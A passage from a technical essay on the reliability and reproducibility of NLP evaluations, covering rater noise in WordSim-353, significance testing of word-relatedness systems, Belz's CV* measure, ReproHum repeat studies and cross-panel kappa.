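x_ij = μ + φ_i + ε_ij,

where μ is the overall mean, φ_i is how far the pair's long-run average lies above or below μ, and ε_ij is that rater's departure from the long-run average. Averaging over k raters leaves the variance of φ unchanged and divides the variance of ε by k. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between pairs:

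R_k = σ_φ² / (σ_φ² + σ_ε²/k).

If r is the reliability of a single rating and the total variance of single ratings is set to 1, then σ_φ² = r and σ_ε² = 1 − r. Substituting these gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910:

R_k = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r].

For WordSim-353, r = 0.59 and k = 13, so

R₁₃ = (13 × 0.59) / (1 + 12 × 0.59) = 7.67 / 8.08 ≈ 0.95.

Two raters per pair would give 0.74 and five would give 0.88. Doubling the panel from 13 to 26 would only raise the figure to 0.97.

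Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on one of their own collections. They estimated r from only two ratings per pair, and the predictions closely followed the measured curve, whose last point required 26 ratings per pair. For the original ratings, they used two methods that need no second collection. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the model's two variances directly, gave 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for an average of 13. For the bootstrap, they drew 13 ratings with replacement from each pair's existing ratings and treated the result as a new collection. They repeated this 100 times and got 0.953.

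The same reasoning applies to the standard deviation. If the ratings of a pair have a standard deviation of 1.7, the standard uncertainty of their average is

1.7 / √13 ≈ 0.47 points.

That is small on a list whose averages run from 0.23 to 10. WordSim-353 is therefore a fairly precise instrument if the instrument is the panel of 13 raters, but an imprecise one if it is a single rater. Noise in the ratings limits a system's correlation with the published averages to about √0.95, or 0.97, which leaves systems plenty of room to improve.

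High k-rater reliability does not guarantee good data. Like the standard uncertainty of an average, it does not reveal errors that all the raters share, and an average can be very stable without representing anyone's opinion. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both single-rater and k-rater reliability, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data that researchers use. They leave open whether the usual thresholds, such as 0.6 for alpha, make sense for averages. They also know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, which many benchmarks use instead of averages.

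### The same pairs rated by a new crowd

Welty and colleagues collected 13 new ratings for each of the 353 pairs on Mechanical Turk, using the original guidelines. The new averages had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the old ones. Alpha was again 0.59, but the average standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 2.06.

The new ratings came well over a decade after the originals, from 50 crowd workers who must have rated about 92 pairs each on average. The original raters each scored a whole set of pairs and, according to Gabrilovich, all had near-native command of English. If the new ratings differ from the old, the comparison can't show which of these changes was responsible.

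The correlation of 0.87 is lower than rating noise alone would produce. Two panels that measured the same long-run averages, each with a reliability of 0.95, should correlate at about √(0.95 × 0.95) = 0.95. The comparison is rough, because the reliabilities come from the ratings' values and the 0.87 comes from their ranks, but it suggests that the two panels' long-run averages differ.

Welty and colleagues say they have no strong baseline for judging whether 0.87 is good. The 95% correlation with Miller and Charles's ratings comes from only 30 pairs, many of them easy to rank. *SimVerb-3500* (2016), a later test of verbs, reports a correlation of 0.91 on the pairs it shares with another dataset. It excluded raters who failed a check question, gave unequal scores to duplicate pairs or showed suspicious patterns, such as using a single rating throughout. 0.87 looks a little low next to these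 figures. VSE's *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, a page of datasets from a university in Prague, includes another crowd's ratings of the WordSim-353 pairs under the original guidelines, which could extend the comparison.

Many of the largest changes involved names. The average for Arafat–peace fell from 6.73 to 1.19. In 2002 Yasser Arafat was the Palestinian leader and had shared a Nobel Peace Prize within the previous decade, and 12 of the 13 original raters gave the pair 4 or more. Careless work by the new raters is unlikely to explain the drop, because random answers would have pulled the average towards 5. For Maradona–football the standard deviation rose from 1.13 to 3.56, a very large spread for this scale, probably because some workers recognised the footballer and others did not. The 50 pairs that changed least included only one pair of names, Harvard–Yale.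 King–cabbage stayed at 0.23, and situation–conclusion moved from 4.81 to 4.80.

Welty and colleagues think the change for Maradona was probably caused by the passage of time, and note that some people on the list had retired or become less popular. It is unclear whether the object being measured or the instrument had changed. When a thermocouple gives a new reading, an engineer can use another thermometer to find out whether the furnace has cooled or the wire has deteriorated. The raters who scored Arafat–peace are part of the instrument, so their knowledge of Arafat affects it, but that knowledge also helps determine how closely the two words are related for English speakers. A benchmark that includes names of living people therefore needs a date as part of its measurand, such as "relatedness to English speakers in 2002".

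The amount of disagreement among raters on each pair was less reproducible than the average rating. The old and new standard deviations correlated at only 0.26 across the pairs. Some of this is unavoidable, since a standard deviation estimated from 13 ratings is itself uncertain by about 20%. A researcher who wanted to mark certain pairs as inherently ambiguous would need more raters than WordSim-353 had.

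### Resolution from pairs of pairs

To estimate resolution, Welty and colleagues built a second instrument. They showed raters two word pairs at a time, such as theater–history and announcement–news, and asked which pair's words were more similar to each other, or whether the two pairs were equally similar. They chose 200 comparisons so that the differences between the pairs' WordSim-353 averages were spread evenly from small to large, and 13 people judged each one.

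The raters in this test did not confirm some of the differences in the averages. Computer–keyboard and planet–sun are 0.4 points apart in WordSim-353, but 80% of the raters called them equally similar. Baseball–season and media–gain are 3.09 points apart, and 92% of the raters chose baseball–season, the pair with the higher average.

The team then kept only the comparisons in which the WordSim-353 averages differed by more than a set threshold, and calculated how often the two instruments agreed. With no threshold, the instruments agreed 75% of the time. Agreement reached 95% at a threshold of 1.8 points, which Welty and colleagues took as the resolution. The re-run ratings gave almost the same figure, 1.85.

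The 1.8-point figure is useful. It is roughly the gap that two averages need before a different panel, asked a different question, will usually put them in the same order. Part of that gap comes from noise in the second panel's answers. The figure isn't resolution as the VIM defines it, because the indication responds to much smaller changes. If one of the 13 raters raises a score by one point, the average rises by 0.08, and the published file shows averages to two decimal places.

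The scatter of the original ratings explains most of the 1.8-point threshold. If each average has a standard uncertainty of 0.47, the difference between two averages has an uncertainty of 0.47 × √2 ≈ 0.67, and it has to exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% agreement is across all comparisons above 1.8 points, including very easy ones, so agreement is probably lower for pairs only just 1.8 points apart.

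Welty and colleagues conclude that the ranks of the pairs are almost meaningless and that any improvement of one system over another is accidental. Without the two control items, the list has 351 pairs, which give 351 × 350 / 2 = 61,425 differences between averages. They describe the 33,359 differences that exceed 1.8 points as less than half of the total, but the share is 54%. They also calculate that 95% of the pairs are statistically equivalent to the nearest 10% of their neighbours.

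That conclusion is too strong. An individual rank may well be uncertain by dozens of places, but Spearman's ρ depends on the order of the whole list, and exchanging neighbours barely affects it. Suppose someone divided the ranked list into ten blocks of about 35 pairs and shuffled each block completely at random. The expected correlation between the shuffled list and the original would be

1 − (35² − 1) / (353² − 1) ≈ 0.99.

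So WordSim-353 can't reliably show whether computer and keyboard are more similar than planet and sun, but it can still measure how well a system orders hundreds of pairs.

### Four systems on three sets of ratings

Welty and colleagues compared four systems taken from *Large-Scale Learning of Word Relatedness with Constraints* (Halawi, Dror and colleagues, 2012). Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA) estimates how related two words are from a large store of human knowledge such as Wikipedia. Temporal Semantic Analysis (TSA) extends ESA with patterns of word use over time, for example in a century of *New York Times* articles. Halawi and colleagues' own system, CLEAR, represents each word as a list of about 100 numbers learned from the sentences in which the word occurs. They trained it on questions and answers from a Yahoo! website, British web pages and film subtitles. Training also makes the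 lists more similar for words that WordNet gives as synonyms. CLEAR+TSA combines the two methods, and Halawi and colleagues report that it does significantly better than either alone.

Welty and colleagues scored all four systems against the original averages, the re-run described above, and a second re-run, which had an alpha of 0.52. They also correlated each system's output with the ratings of one rater at a time. The last two columns give the mean and standard deviation of those correlations.

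| System | Original ratings | First re-run | Second re-run | Single raters, mean | Single raters, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.498 | 0.108 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.519 | 0.114 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.642 | 0.544 | 0.127 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.670 | 0.562 | 0.125 |

The four systems rank in the same order in all three collections, but every score falls. The best system, CLEAR+TSA, drops from 0.841 on the original ratings to 0.748 and then 0.670 on the re-runs. That drop is much larger than the 0.102 gap between the best and worst systems on the original ratings. Within each collection, all four systems are scored against the same ratings, and CLEAR+TSA beats ESA by at least 0.1. Welty and colleagues think the ranking is in some doubt because ESA's score on the original ratings, 0.739, is higher than CLEAR+TSA's on the second re-run.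 This would cast doubt on the ranking only if someone compared scores from different collections.

The fall is still a serious problem for anyone who reads a published score as a fixed property of a system. Extra noise in the new ratings explains little of it. An alpha of 0.52 gives the second re-run's averages a reliability of 0.93 by the Spearman–Brown formula, compared with 0.95 for the original. That difference would have reduced CLEAR+TSA's score only from 0.841 to about 0.83. The rest must come from a change in the averages. The new crowds knew different things about the people on the list, and they may have understood "similarity" differently. The systems' developers could also see the original ratings while they worked, and may have made choices that happened to suit those ratings.

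The drop between the two re-runs is harder to explain. Wong and Paritosh thank Aroyo and Welty for sharing their replication data, so their two collections may be these same two re-runs. If so, the averages from the two re-runs agreed with an alpha of 0.94, yet all four systems scored 0.07 or 0.08 lower on the second. Alpha reflects the size of the differences and ρ reflects the order. Many small changes in order might therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

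CLEAR+TSA's lead over CLEAR is steady across the three collections, at 0.031, 0.033 and 0.028, but CLEAR's lead over TSA falls from 0.026 on the original ratings to 0.009 and 0.007 on the re-runs. Small differences in how researchers calculate the scores also affect the gaps. The ACL's results page lists TSA at 0.80 and CLEAR at 0.81, as first reported, which makes the gap on the original ratings 0.01 rather than 0.026.

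### What the significance tests compared

Welty and colleagues claim that the systems are indistinguishable, based on each system's correlations with individual raters. These correlations vary greatly by rater, from 0.263 to 0.632 for ESA and from 0.293 to 0.703 for CLEAR+TSA. The team ran a t-test on every pair of systems, using the 13 correlations for each system, and found no significant differences (p-values from 0.19 to 0.72).

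Their t and p values match those of an unpaired test, which treats each system's 13 scores as coming from a separate group of raters, although the same raters were used for every system. Every system correlates less well with a rater who has unusual opinions than with one close to the consensus. Suppose three raters give one system correlations of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and another 0.33, 0.53 and 0.73. An unpaired test compares the average difference of 0.03 with the much larger variation among raters. A paired test uses the difference for each rater, which is 0.03 in the second system's favor every time.

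The size of this effect depends on how closely the two systems' scores rise and fall together across raters. If their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂ and the correlation between them is c, the standard deviation of the differences is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2c·s₁s₂).

Welty and colleagues do not report c, but their other figures are enough to calculate how large it would have to be for a difference to be significant. With 13 raters, the difference of 0.064 between ESA and CLEAR+TSA would be significant at the 5% level if c were above about 0.6, which seems likely because the same people's opinions determine both sets of scores. The difference of 0.018 between CLEAR and CLEAR+TSA would need a c of about 0.97, which is possible because one system contains the other, but far from certain. A paired test would therefore probably distinguish the best system from the worst, but might not distinguish systems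 ranked next to each other.

Another problem is that many of the 13 "single raters" are probably two people joined together. Separate panels of 13 and 16 people rated the two parts of the list, and Gabrilovich warns that rater number 4 in the first panel is not necessarily rater number 4 in the second. To obtain 13 raters for the whole list, Welty and colleagues must have joined the columns from the two files. They also seem to have dropped the last three raters of the second panel for at least some pairs, since their standard deviation for morality–importance, 2.48, matches the first 13 ratings in Reichelt's copy of the data, whereas all 16 give 2.24. If two people combined into one rater were generous and strict respectively, the generous person's pairs would move up the combined ranking for that reason alone. That would tend to lower the correlations and make them more erratic.

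The more basic objection is that even a paired test of single raters tests only whether one system agrees better than another with a typical individual. The published scores measure agreement with a panel's average, which has a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for a single rater. Averaging cancels much of the individual variation, so CLEAR+TSA correlates at 0.841 with the average but at 0.562 with a typical single rater. The scatter of single ratings is therefore the wrong measure of uncertainty for the average.

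A more direct test would be to draw 13 of the raters with replacement, average their ratings, score both systems against the new averages and record the difference, then repeat this a few thousand times. If the better system won in nearly every repetition, the raters' noise could not explain its lead. The two re-runs are a rough substitute for this test. If noise alone decided the order of the four systems, and all 24 orders were equally likely, the chance of the original order appearing in both re-runs would be 1 in 576.

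None of this accounts for uncertainty from the choice of words. All three collections use the same 353 pairs, so a system that happens to suit those pairs would have an advantage in all three. An approximate standard error for a correlation over n pairs is (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 1), which is 0.016 for CLEAR+TSA and 0.024 for ESA. Their gap of 0.102 is more than three times the combined error. If we ignore that the systems share many of their mistakes, the gaps between neighbouring systems are about as large as the error, so a different list of words might reverse the order of TSA and CLEAR.

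### A different indication and a different winner

Welty and colleagues also tried a scoring method that accounts for resolution. For every two word pairs, they calculated the distance between the human averages and the distance between the system's outputs. They then computed the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of distances, first using all of them and then leaving out those below a threshold. This correlation depends on the size of the distances as well as their order.

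| System | All 61,425 distances | 33,359 distances above 1.8 | 15,693 distances above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.742 | 0.816 | 0.867 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.651 | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| TSA | 0.576 | 0.621 | 0.668 |
| ESA | 0.506 | 0.553 | 0.598 |

CLEAR now comes first, well ahead of CLEAR+TSA. Welty and colleagues had expected the systems to become more alike as the threshold rose, but the gap between the best and the worst grew slightly. They regard the change of winner as further evidence that the benchmark cannot measure the differences between the systems. Yet they also call the differences in this table statistically significant because of the large number of distances, which is hard to reconcile with that view. The number of distances also overstates the evidence, because all 61,425 come from 351 averages, each of which contributes to 350 distances.

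A simpler explanation is that the two methods measure different things. If three word pairs have human averages of 0, 5 and 10, and a system scores them 0, 0.1 and 1, the order is right and ρ is 1. But the distances between the human averages are 5, 5 and 10, while the system's are 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and these correlate at only 0.59. The distance method penalises a system whose scores are spaced differently from the ratings, and combining CLEAR with TSA may have improved the order while distorting the spacing. Distances also ignore direction, so a system that exactly reversed the raters' scores, making king–cabbage the most similar pair and journey–voyage one of the least, would get a perfect score.

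The reversal is therefore poor evidence about precision, but it does illustrate why a measurement procedure should specify the metric. CLEAR+TSA is better than CLEAR at ranking word pairs, but not at reproducing the distances between them. A search engine that only sorts results needs a good ranking, whereas a program that treats every pair above a cut-off as related also depends on the distances.

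### Which of the 2019 conclusions survive

CLEAR+TSA orders these word pairs better than ESA does, whichever of the three crowds supplies the ratings. WordSim-353 can therefore measure some differences between the four systems, and not every improvement in rank correlation is accidental. CLEAR+TSA's smaller lead over CLEAR is probably also real for this list of words. The evidence that CLEAR is better than TSA is weak, and two systems that are 0.01 apart on a results page should count as tied unless someone has tested the difference directly.

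Welty and colleagues are right that a score means little without information about the ratings behind it. A new system that scored 0.75 against freshly collected ratings would look worse than CLEAR, which scored 0.810 on the old ratings but only 0.715 on the first re-run. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to score both on the same collection, which requires the older system's output for every pair. Welty and colleagues obtained that output for these four systems, but a results page doesn't provide it.

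## Putting a number on reproducibility in language evaluations

When Welty and colleagues collected the WordSim-353 ratings again, the four systems ranked in the same order but all scored lower. Whether that reproduces the original result depends on what "reproduce" means, and computer scientists disagree. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) says a second team reproduces a result if it uses materials partly supplied by the original authors, and replicates it if it uses none of theirs. The ACM used the two words the other way round until a standards body asked it to follow wider scientific usage. Drummond argued in 2009 that repeating an experiment exactly is replication, and reaching the same result by different means is reproduction. Rougier and others define reproduction as running the same software on the same data, and replication as writing new software from the published description.

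In *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (natural language processing), Belz (2022) finds that no two of the definitions of reproducibility in use fully agree and that none matches the VIM's. Belz proposes adopting the VIM's definitions unchanged. Under these definitions, repeatability and reproducibility are properties of a set of measurements, not of a system, a score or a conclusion, and they come in degrees.

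Yes-or-no verdicts on whether a study was reproduced have worked badly. Four teams repeated the same essay-scoring study in 2020 and found similarly large deviations, but according to *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), only one concluded that the repeat had failed. A number would show that the four teams had found much the same thing, though it would not settle what counts as failure. Belz does not claim that a number answers every question about a repeat, such as whether others can rebuild the system or whether the original conclusions still hold.

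### Objects, conditions and values

In Belz's formal version, a measurement Mᵢ takes a measurand m, an object O, a time tᵢ and a set of conditions Cᵢ, and returns a value vᵢ:

Mᵢ : (m, O, tᵢ, Cᵢ) ↦ vᵢ.

Reproducibility is the precision of the values from several such measurements:

R = Precision(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ).

If the conditions are identical every time, the result is repeatability, which Belz writes as R⁰. In a language evaluation, the object being measured is a system. The conditions cover the system's code, compilation and training, the metric's definition and implementation, the test set, the procedure for obtaining and scoring the outputs, and who carried it out.

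Belz takes the measurand to be the evaluation measure itself, such as rated fluency. This definition leaves out validity, so high reproducibility does not guarantee a good measure or a good system. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a test in which language models repeatedly extracted the structure of annotated prompts. The more stable of two Mistral models in that test was less accurate than the other.

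*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) illustrates the scheme with seven weighings of a torc, an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. The readings range from 87.2 to 92 grams. In 2021 one set of scales gave 87.47 and 87.37 grams and another gave 88.1 twice, so readings differed by at most 0.1 gram on the same scales and by about 0.7 between scales. The two readings of 92 grams apparently predate a treatment in 1991, when conservators scraped off dirt and immersed the torc in acid. Without those two, the standard deviation drops from 2.2 grams to 0.4. If so, the torc was heavier when they were taken, and it would be a mistake to count the lost dirt as imprecision in the scales. A similar doubt arises whenever a team retrains a system before scoring it, because a different score may reflect a change in the system.

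The museum's records allow only what Belz calls a one-phase assessment, which means gathering the existing values, noting any conditions the records mention, and calculating the precision once. A team that plans its repeats can do better with two phases. It first repeats the evaluation with every condition fixed, and if the values scatter too much, it looks for a condition it overlooked. Then it changes some conditions, such as the raters, and calculates the precision again.

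Belz would estimate the effect of the change by subtracting the spread under fixed conditions from the spread under changed conditions. That understates the effect, because the squares of independent contributions add up, as in the GUM. If the spread is 5% under fixed conditions and 13% with new raters, the new raters contribute √(13² − 5²) = 12%, rather than the 8% that subtraction gives.

### CV*, a coefficient of variation for small samples

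The VIM does not prescribe a formula for precision. Belz uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no units, so in principle it allows comparisons between, say, a rating out of 7 and a percentage. Most language evaluations have only one or two repeats, and standard deviations from so few values tend to be too small. Belz therefore adds two corrections:

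CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|, where s* = s / c₄(n).

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean (no longer the measurand) and s is their ordinary standard deviation. The constant c₄(n) is 0.798 for two scores, 0.886 for three and 0.965 for eight. A low CV* means good reproducibility.

Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, apply the formula to PASS, a program that writes football match reports. In the original evaluation, 20 people gave the reports an average of 5.64 for clarity on a scale from 1 to 7. A second team showed the same reports to other people, on a slightly different rating page, and got 6.30. The method first shifts the scale so that it starts at 0, which turns the scores into 4.64 and 5.30. Their mean is 4.97, s is 0.66/√2 ≈ 0.467, and s* is 0.467/0.798 ≈ 0.585, so

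CV* = 100 × 1.125 × 0.585 / 4.97 ≈ 13.2.

The figure was 16.4 for fluency, but only 6.1 for a simpler task in which readers guessed which team's supporters a report was written for.

With two scores, the corrections nearly cancel the √2, so CV* is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their mean. Here that is 0.66/4.97, or 13.3%. Many of the published CV* values are therefore essentially percentage differences between two scores.

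### Eight scores for each essay grader

The longest series of repeat evaluations covers programs by Vajjala and Rama that grade essays by learners of German, Italian and Czech. The programs are scored by weighted F1. For each grade, F1 combines the share of essays given that grade that deserved it with the share of essays deserving it that received it. Weighted F1 averages these results in proportion to the number of essays in each grade. Four teams produced seven further scores for each program. They all used the grades already in the dataset, so they repeated the scoring of the programs but not the human grading of the essays.

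| Information the program uses | Original score | Seven repeats | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.726 | 0.680–0.732 | 3.8 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 0.703 | 0.650–0.711 | 4.5 |
| Word sequences | 0.721 | 0.603–0.740 | 10.6 |
| Essay length only | 0.428 | 0.426–0.600 | 14.6 |
| Embeddings (words as lists of numbers) | 0.693 | 0.391–0.692 | 17.0 |
| Length, vocabulary, errors and similar | 0.449 | 0.433–0.698 | 17.1 |

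Versions of the programs that were also given the essay's language as input had nearly the same CV* as those that were not. Belz, Popović and Mille infer that syntactic information is easy to reproduce and that embeddings and features specific to essay grading are hard to reproduce, but the individual scores suggest less general explanations.

Seven of the eight scores for embeddings lie between 0.658 and 0.693. The eighth, 0.391, comes from a team that rewrote the software in a different programming language. Without that score, CV* falls from 17.0 to about 2.5, which is better than either syntactic program's. The high CV* is therefore weak evidence that embeddings in general reproduce badly, because it depends on one rewritten program.

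The length-only program probably has a high CV* because of a fault in the code. Three of the four teams reported that the original evaluation seemed to compute macro-F1, which counts every grade equally however few essays it has. The original 0.428 and one team's 0.426 would then measure a different quantity from the five scores between 0.574 and 0.600. The program in the last row also has low scores from the same two sources and uses the same type of classifier, so the fault may have affected it too. If so, CV* does not measure precision in these rows, because the VIM requires all the values to share one measurand. A high CV* is still useful, and Belz suggests treating it as a reason to check the code.

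The scores for parts of speech fall into two groups, four at 0.680 or 0.681 and four between 0.722 and 0.732, though they look stable overall. One researcher, Bestgen, ran the original code with the same random seed and got 0.680 on a Mac but 0.722 in a Docker container, a package that fixes the versions of the supporting software. For word sequences, the same change raised the score from 0.606 to 0.720. Differences of that size would count as impressive progress in many papers. A single CV* does not show the two groups, and finding the cause required the record of conditions.

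*QRA++* (Belz, 2025) compares four sets of scores that share test data and random seed with four that do not. Across eleven versions of the programs, the mean CV* is 8.7 for the matched sets and 14.9 for the others. The matched sets vary less, as expected, but the unmatched group includes the rewritten software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data and seeds.

Repeating an evaluation rarely produces exactly the same score, even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. In the 2021 review, the repeated score matched the original in only 14% of 513 pairs. In 60% of the remaining pairs the repeated score was worse, which Belz takes as a sign that researchers tend to publish their better results. Scores can also vary with the software used to compute them. For one text simplifier, different scripts for the metric BLEU gave between 84.2 and 85.6 on the same outputs. Every team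 used the same script for another metric, SARI, and got 30.65 each time.

### ReproHum and the repetition of human ratings

Nearly all of those 513 pairs came from automatic metrics. Repeating an evaluation in which people rate a system's outputs requires new raters, and often there is too little information even to begin. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that only about 5% of human evaluations in NLP could be repeated without significant barriers, or 20% with help from the original authors. ReproHum, a project with more than 20 partner laboratories, had the same problem when it looked for experiments to repeat. Only 13% of the papers were suitable, and the team had to rethink its whole design (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*).

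ReproHum now repeats the evaluation of one quality criterion on one dataset at a time and assigns two laboratories to each experiment. The laboratories follow a common procedure, record the details on a standard datasheet and may not discuss their work with each other. In the first batch, the organisers tried to match every detail of the original experiment. They later gave this up as infeasible and argued that a sound evaluation should withstand minor differences. Where the original left something unclear, both laboratories used the same agreed substitute.

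*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments. The last column of the table compares each repeat with the original.

| What people judged | Raters in each study | Mean CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which output is closest in meaning to the input | 120 in each repeat | 4.1 | 6 of 6, twice |
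| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a restyled sentence keeps its meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The new readability panel gave every system a lower score than the original panel had (4.71 became 3.85, for example) but ranked the systems in the same order. The experiment on scientific definitions was much less reproducible. Originally, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the clear differences between the systems had disappeared.

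CV* alone does not distinguish a stricter panel from a reversed conclusion, and Belz designed QRA++ partly to do so. It keeps CV* for single scores and adds correlations for sets of scores, agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha for category labels, and a measure P for findings. For two experiments on k systems,

P = (pairs of systems in the same order both times) / [k(k − 1)/2].

In one study of generated news headlines, P was 0 for overall quality, with a CV* of 44.8, and 0.67 for social and political acceptability, with a CV* of 10.5. Reproducibility can therefore vary greatly between criteria in the same study. However, P counts the reversal of a near-tie as heavily as the reversal of a large gap, and with only two systems, chance alone would preserve their order half the time.

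Laboratories' own conclusions about reproducibility don't always match these figures. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had raters rank three explanations by how much they covered, for each of 40 fact-checked claims. They found slight variation and upheld the main conclusions, but the CV* is 28.2 when both laboratories' repeats are included. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), a study of fluency ratings, also had the same people rate again at a different time, which comes closer to testing repeatability. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings for meaningful comparisons.

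Where a repeat contradicted the original, the 2025 organisers also had large language models do the rating. The models' ratings agreed with the original on scientific definitions and with one of the two repeats on summary quality, but were inconclusive on restyled sentences. Belz and colleagues treat such agreement as evidence of which result is more typical and stress that the odd result may simply come from an unusual group of raters. But a language model is a different measuring system, so its agreement with one panel can't establish what a larger panel of people would have answered.

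Among 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, those with more raters tended to have a lower CV*. The average CV* was 16.4 in experiments where people compared outputs and 23.1 in those where they rated each output directly. However, experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in several others, and part of the apparent advantage of comparisons may come from how CV* treats their scales. The organisers expect the 2025 round to be the last, so this set of experiments may not grow much.

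### Scale, sample size and thresholds

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes sense only if the scale's zero is not arbitrary. The five furnace readings in the first section had a standard deviation of 0.32 degrees around a mean of 265 °C, or 0.12% of the mean. In kelvins, the mean is 538 and the same standard deviation is only 0.06% of it. Belz's rule of shifting every scale to start at 0 makes the calculation consistent across scales, but a rating scale still has no natural zero.

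In the summary-quality experiment, the same ratings give three different values of CV* depending on the scale used. Raters gave the better of two summaries rank 1 and the other rank 2, and one system's average rank was 1.38 in the original and 1.27 and 1.49 in the repeats. Shifting the scale to start at 0 changes these averages to 0.38, 0.27 and 0.49, with a CV* of 35.4. Without the shift, CV* would be 9.7. If the researchers had instead reported how often the system ranked first (62%, 73% and 51%), CV* would be 21.7.

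Scores near zero also inflate CV*. In another experiment, the same groups of raters counted how many facts in a text the data supported and how many it contradicted. CV* was 11.9 for supported facts and 84.8 for contradicted ones, probably in part because contradictions were rarer. By contrast, the experiment on closeness in meaning used scores from −100 to +100. The shift adds 100 to each score, so a change from −6 to −3 has little effect on CV*. Reporting the standard deviation in the scale's own units, alongside the gap between systems, would avoid these problems.

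Having few repeats also makes these estimates imprecise. For the two clarity scores of PASS, Belz, Popović and Mille give a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation that runs from −2.75 to 3.92, although a standard deviation can't be negative. The usual interval, based on the chi-squared distribution, would run from about 0.2 to 15 on a scale only six points wide, so two scores are almost no help in predicting a third. Even with eight scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere between two-thirds of the estimate and twice the estimate, so the essay graders' 3.8 and 4.5 are indistinguishable.

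There is also no agreed threshold for a good CV*. In *QRA++*, Belz suggests below about 12 for human ratings and below 1 for automatic metrics, provided the outputs and all the recorded conditions are the same. The 2025 ReproNLP report rates the reproducibility of human evaluations as good up to about 10, medium up to about 30 and poor beyond that. Biologists accept values under 10% for enzyme assays but over 300% for some virus counts. Researchers who use the plain coefficient of variation for automatic tests set other limits. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026), a study of how quickly language models begin to answer, sets the limit at 3%. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026), a study of search, treats values below 2% as highly stable.

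A threshold is more useful if it depends on the difference someone wants to detect. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 identical runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well AI agents use software tools. In each run, a language model writes new marking criteria and applies them. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The coefficient of variation is 7.8%, which would count as good for human ratings. But if a second system varied as much, the two would have to be about 15 points apart (1.96 × √2 × 5.4) for a single run of each to separate them reliably, and many leaderboard gaps are far smaller.

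### Agreement between raters in different cities

CV* needs only a system's final scores, which researchers can usually take from published papers. But two panels can produce the same final score while disagreeing about most of the items, because opposite disagreements cancel in an average. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, compare the individual labels instead. Their statistic, cross-kappa, has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha:

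κₓ = 1 − d_o / d_e.

Each comparison pairs a label from one panel with a label from the other. The observed disagreement d_o is the average over pairs of labels for the same item, and the expected disagreement d_e is the average over all pairs, regardless of item. For numerical ratings, the disagreement between two labels is their squared difference, as in alpha. For categories, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives an example with four items and two panels of two people. The disagreement rate is 0.25 for the 16 same-item pairs and 0.4375 for all 64 pairs, so κₓ = 1 − 0.25/0.4375 ≈ 0.43.

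If the members of each panel disagree among themselves, κₓ will be low even when the panels hold the same views on average. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide it by the reliability within each panel:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(IRR_X × IRR_Y),

where IRR is inter-rater reliability. The result approximates the correlation between the two panels' long-run averages, and a perfect repeat would score 1.

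They tried this on about four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest judged the same videos using the same platform and questionnaire, choosing among 31 labels. In the VIM's terms, the experiment kept the procedure constant and changed the operators and their location. The table gives the reliability within each city, then κₓ for two pairs of cities, with the normalised value in brackets.

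| Label | Mexico City | Kuala Lumpur | Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City and Budapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.96) | 0.52 (0.91) |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.49 (0.85) | 0.47 (0.91) |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.04 (0.21) | 0.08 (0.69) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.23 | −0.03 (−0.06) | 0.27 (0.85) |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.04 (0.19) | 0.07 (0.90) |

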